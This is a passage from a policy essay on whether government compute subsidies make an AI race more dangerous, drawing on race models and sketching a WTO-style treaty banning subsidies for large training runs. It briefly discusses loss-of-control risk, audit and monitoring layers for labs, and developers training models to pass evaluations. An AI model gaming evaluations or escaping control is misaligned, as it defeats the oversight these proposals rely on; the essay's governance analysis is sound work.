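The 75 per cent probability of disaster is an assumption. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates the 69 months from them. If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though the researchers were not asked about a full-speed race. The model is therefore better evidence that competition encourages haste than of how dangerous that haste is.

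Gan's equations give a rough idea of the effect of subsidies, although Gan does not model them directly. If every lab had 10 per cent more compute and still put half of it into research, the race would take about 17.5 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 76 per cent. A tax break worth 4 per cent of investment, as in the Virginia example, would shorten the race by about a week if the labs spent it all on compute.

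Labs in this model would not speed up at all if given more compute. They already have more than they choose to use for research, so they would hold research steady and give the extra to customers. This result depends on a simplification, since the labs' payoffs leave out what customers pay them. Gan also assumes that total compute does not speed up safety research, which biases the model against subsidies. Still, if the prize drives the race, limiting subsidies will do much less than limiting speed.

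A subsidy that creates a new competitor could matter more. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors increase the danger of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it raises the risk if the number of companies is above a critical level. When there are few companies, they may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed.

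Above that number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company reasons that a rival's disaster would hurt it anyway, so it may as well try to win. This result is awkward for governments that subsidise new national AI companies to reduce their dependence on foreign ones. But the researchers also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, because it could encourage private competitors to be more careful. A ban on all public funding for AI development would also block such a project.

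### When only one country holds back

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), examines restraint between two countries. Its payoffs are also illustrative and follow the same order as in the subsidy game. Advancing alone is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, a mutual race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6.

The leading country starts six months ahead, and the less careful follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone adopts a monthly limit on risk, the probability rises to 97 per cent, because the limit slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when AI is very powerful. But if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent, almost as much as it would with a joint pause of the same length.

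That second result assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower carries on, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 per cent. The leader also cannot pause alone for much more than 12 months without being overtaken. Two countries that pause together can wait longer, and if the danger does end when the first country finishes, a joint pause of 36 months lowers the probability to 2.3 per cent.

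According to the companion paper, cheap compute can also make a joint pause harder to sustain. If countries keep installing chips during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up faster each month, leaving the other less time to respond. In the paper's main example, the pause remains worth keeping for 18.9 months if compute doubles every six months, but for only 10.9 months if it doubles every three. This may be a better reason to limit compute subsidies than their direct effect on the race, since it holds even if today's labs have all the compute they want. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs and monitoring costs.

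### The case for leaving compute subsidies alone

Subsidies can help other countries by making chips cheaper. In their study of chip subsidies, Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22 per cent in chipmaking. On the usual definition, a chip that costs $100 to make would cost $78 after the factory's total output had doubled, and $61 after it had doubled again. They also find strong evidence that this learning crosses borders, probably through shared customers and suppliers, joint research and engineers who change jobs. Norland's subsidy might therefore lower Southmark's costs too.

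Companies and governments can cut off this exchange, as the United States has partly done to China with its export controls. Foreign chipmakers then mainly lose business, as Goldberg and colleagues note, although foreign buyers may still get cheaper or better chips. Benefits to trade do not necessarily improve safety, because cheaper chips for everyone raise the risk in the Jensen model when θ is high.

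Much public support is for using AI rather than building the most advanced systems, and a subsidy that helps a hospital run an existing model does little to speed up a race. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing provides 100 million yuan a year in compute subsidies and Shenzhen 500 million, covering up to half of a company's compute costs. It finds that such subsidies ultimately benefit consumers through better products, but are worth their cost only when compute is cheap enough.

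Some of the money may still reach the leading developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines how a developer can change its fees in response to a subsidy for its customers. Suppose a startup pays $100 a month for a model and the government begins to cover half its bill. If the developer raises the price to $120, the startup and the government each pay $60, and the developer has an extra $20 a month that it could spend on its next model.

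Safety research also needs compute, and in the Jensen model, doubling safety compute while leaving performance unchanged multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.4. But a government cannot easily confine a subsidy to safety, because the same chips serve both purposes. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of compute for performance and 10 for safety, and a government gives it another 10 for safety only. The developer can use those 10 for safety and move its own 10 to performance. With θ at 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster would then fall by about 8 per cent.

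That is the worst case, and labs might not move everything. In Gan's model of the three labs, when each must use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5 per cent, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. The problem is smaller still for a university group that studies safety on a public supercomputer without building a competing system.

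The most powerful political argument for subsidies is that a less careful rival might win the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments may face a harder choice between progress and safety if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

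The fear of falling behind a less careful rival is reasonable, and Gan's figures on one-sided limits support it. It is a weaker argument against a mutual limit, which need not change who is ahead. The exception is a limit that one side can evade, for instance by routing money through state-owned companies. Each government may also believe that it is the careful one. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often lowers safety. Helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if the rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

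A subsidy meant to keep a country ahead may also make its rival more reckless. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This casts some doubt on the idea that a huge subsidy to one developer will persuade the others to stop competing. Governments and AI companies may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, but the experiment measured how people act when they are behind, which is only an assumption in models of AI races.

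### Evidence that would help

Whether a subsidy makes an AI race more dangerous depends first on whether it adds any compute. If Norland pays a company to build a data centre there instead of in Southmark, Southmark loses the investment but the race goes no faster. Researchers could look at what happens when a government ends a tax break. If the cancelled projects reappear elsewhere at the same size, the tax break mostly affected where they were built. While TSMC's customers want more AI chips than it can make, a subsidy for data centres may mainly decide who gets the chips. A subsidy for new chip plants is more likely to increase the total supply of chips, though only after several years.

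The case for treating the subsidy as a shared harm also depends on how recipients use the compute. Records showing that most of it went into training the largest new models would support that case, which would be much weaker if the compute went mainly to hospitals, universities and small companies that run existing models. Recipients' other spending matters too, because a grant for one purpose can free their own money for another.

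Researchers could use the Jensen model to test whether extra compute makes development safer, by tracking how much safety work developers need to keep the rate of serious failures constant as their systems improve. If a developer doubles the compute it uses for performance and must more than double its safety compute to hold that rate, θ is above the threshold and cheaper compute for everyone probably lowers safety. If it can hold the rate with less than double, a general subsidy may do some good. Developers hold most of the data, and the test would have to rely on failures common enough to count, so a system could pass and still carry a small, unmeasured risk of catastrophe.

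## What a ban on AI racing subsidies would need

If governments came to believe that cheap computing power makes the race for advanced AI more dangerous, they might want a treaty that bans them from subsidizing that computing power. They could start from the Fisheries Subsidies Agreement, which can prohibit subsidies for fishing an overfished stock even if no other country has lost trade. Adapting it to AI is a thought experiment, but it helps separate the drafting problems that trade law has already solved from those it hasn't.

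### Which support to cover

The fisheries agreement uses the SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy, and an AI ban could do the same. That definition does not mention lost sales or depressed prices, so drafters could keep the tests of financial contribution, benefit and specificity without requiring proof of trade harm. The ban could then cover subsidies to companies that sell AI as a service, which the SCM Agreement's remedies mostly do not cover.

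The benefit test would serve a new purpose here by excluding state funding that does little to speed up AI development. If a state fund buys shares in an AI developer on terms that private investors would accept, the developer could probably have raised the money anyway.

Drafters would have to add payments for AI development work to the list of financial contributions. The list includes government purchases of goods but not of services, so a ministry could pay a company to develop a model and call the payment a purchase of services.

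Whether to keep the specificity requirement is a harder choice. Keeping it would exempt general tax rules, such as the American deduction for new equipment, even when AI companies gain a lot from them. Without it, the treaty would cover every country's ordinary company tax, and few governments would sign it.

As with fishing subsidies, a subsidy should count against the government that pays it, wherever the recipient operates. Otherwise a government could avoid the ban by financing a data centre abroad.

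### What would set off the ban

| Trigger | Nearest fisheries rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a compute threshold | None | Applies before the run starts | Size is only a rough guide to danger |
| A failed safety evaluation | Overfished stocks | Closer to the actual risk | The result may come after the money is gone |
| Development outside an agreed safety regime | Unregulated high seas | Gives countries a reason to join the regime | Governments must create the regime first |

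Compute thresholds already exist in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the treaty set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days.

A fixed compute threshold would soon go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a ninth of that in two years and escape the ban. Developers could also stay under the threshold by training several smaller models and combining them.

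An evaluation measures what a model can do, which is closer to what governments care about. But evaluators normally test a model after training has begun, and often after it has finished. The treaty would therefore have to make governments recover subsidies they had already paid, as EU state aid law does. Relying on evaluations would also give developers a financial reason to train their models to pass the tests.

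The most workable version would bar governments from supporting any training run above a set threshold unless independent assessors had cleared it in advance. A government would therefore be unable to protect its subsidies by avoiding an assessment, as it can under the fisheries rule on overfished stocks.

### Who would decide

The treaty would need a joint body of technical assessors. A coastal country can catch a foreign trawler in its own waters, but it cannot inspect a foreign data centre. If Norland assessed its own developers, it would be tempted to clear them all, and if Southmark assessed them, it could cut off a commercial rival's support whenever it liked. Members could draw a few assessors at random for each case, as the WTO's interim appeal arrangement does with its arbitrators.

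The assessors would also need information that countries do not normally share. If each of the 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses 140 megawatts for a month. That is hard to hide, but only the developer's records would show whether the chips are training one large model or answering customers' questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the monitoring of known compute as an open research question. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development.

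### Exceptions, reporting and disputes

A compute threshold would make many exceptions unnecessary. Most university safety research uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and so would AI that a poorer country supports for hospitals or local languages. A safety project that needed a larger run could ask the assessors for clearance. The fisheries agreement lets governments subsidise fishing of an overfished stock if any suitable recovery measure is in place. An AI treaty should be stricter and require the subsidised work itself to reduce risk.

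A blanket exemption for poorer countries would be risky, since a large developer could put a subsidised data centre in one of them. Members could instead pay for safety research together. *Subsidies and Future PTAs* (2025) suggests that partners in a trade agreement could set up a shared fund for subsidies that benefit a whole supply chain, with contributions based on market size or expected gain. Safety research would suit such a fund because every country benefits if it works.

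Governments would have to report support before they paid it. The EU has proposed that WTO rules treat reported subsidies better than unreported ones. The treaty could go further by presuming that unreported support for a large developer breaks the ban. The assessors could keep commercially or militarily sensitive details confidential.

The dispute procedure would have to be much faster than the WTO's. The panel report in DS623 took 22 months, even though the United States admitted the breach. In Gan's main scenario, the whole race takes 18 months. Payments would therefore have to stop when a case began. The members would also have to give up appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body. According to Naidu, Brazil has already asked WTO members to promise not to "appeal into the void", which means appealing to the Appellate Body while it is unable to hear cases.

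The expiry clause in the fisheries agreement helps any government that dislikes the existing bans. An AI treaty could reverse that incentive by halving the threshold every two years unless members agreed on another figure. A government that wanted to subsidise bigger runs would then have to negotiate. A long deadlock, however, would bring ordinary commercial models under the ban.

### A draft clause and three tests

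The core of the ban might read:

> 1. No Party shall subsidise AI training that uses more than 10²⁶ operations unless the Assessors have cleared it in advance.
> 2. "Subsidy" has the meaning in Articles 1 and 2 of the SCM Agreement. It also includes payment for development work if the developer may use the results commercially.
> 3. Support for chips, buildings or electricity counts to the extent that the recipient uses them for such training or supplies them to someone who does.
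> 4. A Party shall notify support before paying it. If it does not, the Assessors may presume that paragraph 1 applies.

**A chip-plant grant.** Norland gives its chipmaker $1 billion for a plant. Under paragraph 3, the grant is unlawful to the extent that the plant's chips end up in uncleared training runs, so if 5 per cent of them do, $50 million is unlawful. But the plant opens years after Norland has paid, and the chipmaker may sell to server makers without knowing who will use the chips. The clause would therefore rarely affect the grant, even though it formally covers it. This is a serious gap, because a new chip plant is more likely than a data-centre tax break to increase the world's supply of compute. Norland could narrow the gap by requiring the chipmaker to sell AI chips only to buyers that report their large training runs.

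**A data-centre tax break.** A company saves $41 million in sales tax on a $1 billion data centre, as in the Virginia example, and uses 30 per cent of the site for a training run that the assessors have not cleared. The same share of the tax break, about $12.3 million, is unlawful. The company can keep the whole tax break lawfully by moving the training to a building that gets no tax break and serving customers from the subsidised one.

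A better rule would apply to the company, much as the rule on illegal fishing can apply to a vessel's operator. A developer that carried out an uncleared run anywhere would lose all its specific support. If it had $10 billion of data centres with the same tax break, it would lose $410 million. Even then, a company that spends $100 billion a year might accept the loss.

**A military AI contract.** In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contract to adapt an existing model would normally fall below the threshold. Paragraph 2 would apply if the department instead paid for a new model above the threshold, let the company sell it, and gave the company better terms than a private customer would have. The WTO reasoned similarly about NASA's research for Boeing.

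If the department kept the model for itself, the clause would not apply. Yet a secret military project could be the most dangerous kind of racing. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which a US government project builds advanced AI and seeks control over its development worldwide. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI in this scenario as high. Drafters could delete the words about commercial use, but then the treaty would be a form of arms control, and the governments with the largest military programmes would be much less likely to join.

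### Would such a ban be worth having?

Private money pays for most of the race, and in the race models slightly cheaper compute brings advanced AI forward only a little. This is a nearly decisive objection to banning subsidies for the leading American developers. The objection is weaker where public money creates a competitor that would not otherwise exist, because an extra competitor adds much more danger in those models. A treaty with limited political support might do best to focus on state-backed newcomers, although those are the companies that governments outside the United States and China most want to fund.

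Governments could also relabel their support as procurement, defence spending or general tax relief. Judges can examine what the support does, whatever it is called, as they did with NASA's contracts. Some forms of relabelling are also expensive. If AI developers make 5 per cent of the purchases eligible for a tax break open to every company, giving them $1 billion through it costs $20 billion. Relabelling the support as defence spending costs less, and secrecy makes it hard to detect.

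The lack of agreed science is a deeper problem. Fisheries scientists can estimate how many hake are left and how fast they breed, but AI researchers have no comparable measure of how close a system is to causing a catastrophe. A compute threshold is only a proxy. The best reply is that fisheries negotiators also banned subsidies for fishing the unregulated high seas, a rule that needs no stock assessment. A mistaken finding would also do limited harm, because the developer would lose public money but could continue with its own. A subsidy ban is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban on development, but it would achieve less for the same reason.

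Finally, governments would invoke security. USTR's *US WTO Reform Paper* (2025) repeated the US view that only a government can judge its own essential security interests. *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. Adopting one requires a three-quarters majority under the WTO's founding treaty. Naidu warns that a fully self-judging exception would create a "zone of immunity" for the industrial policy of powerful countries. Under such an exception, a member could exempt its whole AI programme by declaring it essential to security.

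A separate AI treaty could let members withdraw instead of giving them an exception like the WTO's. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A similar clause in an AI treaty would mean that a government could not quietly drop its own restraint while still benefiting from the other members' restraint. The clause would not stop a determined government, as North Korea showed when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the other members would at least have a warning.

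### The WTO reform talks

WTO members usually adopt new rules by consensus, and they took 21 years to agree on fishing subsidies. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the March 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon closed without an overall declaration or agreement on the core priorities. Ministers did settle on a direction for reform talks, according to IISD. The talks now have four tracks, and the "level playing field" track covers subsidies.

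The Office of the US Trade Representative wrote in its 2025 paper that WTO talks on excess capacity would produce weak obligations with loopholes, because the countries responsible will not change their economic systems. It also denied that the WTO has any authority over economic security. The US government would probably treat an AI race as an economic security issue and refuse to discuss it at the WTO.

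The EU's position is the closest to what a ban on AI racing subsidies would require. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform* called for stronger subsidy rules, and for new ones in areas that the SCM Agreement does not cover, to reduce "negative spillovers on other Members". But the EU was referring to trade effects, such as those of excess capacity. Its first detailed ideas, mentioned in its *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), concern state enterprises.

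China's position paper of February 2026, which Naidu quotes, rejects "one-sided narratives" about fairness and objects to measuring fairness by market share or trade balances. A compute threshold would meet that objection, since it applies to every country alike. But a ban limited to subsidies would restrict China more than the United States, because American developers raise most of their money from private investors and customers, while state banks and state-owned companies pay for much of China's computing power. China could reasonably ask for a limit on private spending in return, and the treaty would then restrict AI development in general.

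The African Group wants more freedom to subsidise and proposes reviving Article 8, the SCM Agreement's lapsed list of protected subsidies. It considers the old ceilings too low for the cost of cutting emissions. Naidu calls this the most precise proposal from developing countries. At the old ceiling of 75 per cent for industrial research, the article would protect $300 million of a $400 million AI research programme from claims under the SCM Agreement only. Members would still have to state clearly that this protection did not override a separate AI ban.

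These positions do not suggest that a deal on any kind of subsidy is near. The WTO (2026) reports that members considered papers from Australia and Paraguay at the level playing field session in October and continued to discuss reporting. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the talks as a way to keep discussion going until the politics changes. On 30 November, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala said progress remained too slow and urged members to use 2027 to prepare for the next ministerial conference in 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

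The EU hopes to loosen the WTO's consensus rule. It argues that consensus does not mean unanimity, and suggests that a government with doubts could abstain or opt out instead of blocking everyone else. That could help with a trade rule that mainly benefits those who join, but it would help much less with a ban on AI subsidies, because the governments most likely to opt out are the ones whose subsidies matter.

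### A smaller group, or just two countries

The United States and the EU both want to make it easier for some WTO members to reach agreements without the rest, but such agreements remain contentious. In October 2026 the United States criticised the Director-General for formally accepting the deposit of one on electronic commerce, while the EU defended her right to do so, as Trade β Blog reported. In *A Plan to Revitalise the World Trade Organization*, García Bercero (2026) argues that the EU and other middle powers should be ready to act outside the WTO if necessary.

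Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland signed the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS) in November 2024. It bans certain fossil fuel subsidies, with exceptions, because they harm the climate. This is a second subsidy ban based on damage to a shared resource, and it shows that a small group of governments can agree on one. *Subsidies and Future PTAs* recommends using smaller trade agreements to test new prohibitions of this kind. Such agreements could also weigh a subsidy's harm against its public benefits.

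But none of the four is a major fossil fuel producer, so the ban required them to change relatively little. Norway, a large oil and gas exporter, took part in the talks but did not sign with the others. An AI treaty could similarly attract only countries that have no leading developers to subsidise. It would have more effect if the members included the EU, Japan and South Korea, which subsidise makers of chips and chipmaking equipment and could attach conditions to that support.

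A truce between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading AI developers. The transatlantic truce over Airbus and Boeing shows that two governments can hold back from a subsidy fight for years without a working appeals court. It also shows the weakness of such a deal, since the two sides are now arguing over a loan whose terms the United States has not seen. A hidden AI subsidy could do its damage while the other side was still asking about it. The United States and China would need to agree on disclosure at the start, including for Chinese state-owned companies and US defence contracts.

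### Safety conditions and the White House accord

A government can attach safety conditions to its own subsidies without waiting for other governments. The CHIPS Act already requires grant recipients to limit their expansion in China, and under Germany's grant, the Dresden plant must fill priority orders in a shortage. A government could similarly require AI companies to accept outside evaluations and to stop a training run if a model fails. WTO rules would not prevent this, because the conditions don't concern exports or local content.

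A company will accept such conditions only if the subsidy is worth more than they cost to meet. For example, if a safety rule would delay a model by three months and the model would earn $500 million a month, the delay would cost the developer $1.5 billion, so it would turn down a $1 billion grant. Conditions therefore have more influence over chip plants, where public support can approach half the cost, than over data centres, where it is often a few per cent.

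Gan's model suggests a more radical condition, that labs publish their capability findings at once in return for government support. If every lab did so, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. But in practice, labs would publish late or hold some research back, and foreign rivals would also get the findings. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to greatly increase the risk of misuse, such as making biological weapons.

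The American government has so far asked leading companies for voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for four layers of control at each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
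- an internal team that checks that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. The accord has no penalties, though it leaves room for later laws, and it does not require companies to publish the audit results.

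The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because getting ahead would benefit each lab as much as before. The audits could reduce the danger if they led labs to do more safety work. But even if every lab gave a quarter of its compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model would be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited research. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster, which would undo roughly 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. The model does not measure how well audits work.

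The accord would still help the drafters of a subsidy ban. Its outside evaluators could supply much of the evidence that the assessors need, and the American government could make the four layers a condition of every grant and tax credit. But no Chinese company has signed the accord, so it is not yet an agreed regime that could trigger an international ban.

### Limiting development directly

Barnett and Scher would restrict the dangerous activity itself rather than subsidies. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI work, and later to use it for an international halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high if governments continue with light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits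 and might have to last for decades.

A less drastic limit could also have a large effect in Gan's model. A common rule that delayed the three labs by no more than 12 months would lower the probability of catastrophe from the assumed 75 per cent to 47 per cent. A subsidy ban that cut their compute by a tenth would barely change that probability.

A direct limit would need much the same things as the subsidy ban, including a threshold, trusted assessors and access to developers' records. Once governments had these, it would be odd to use them only on publicly funded training runs. The subsidy ban's one practical advantage is that a finance ministry can stop its own payments without new legal power over private companies.
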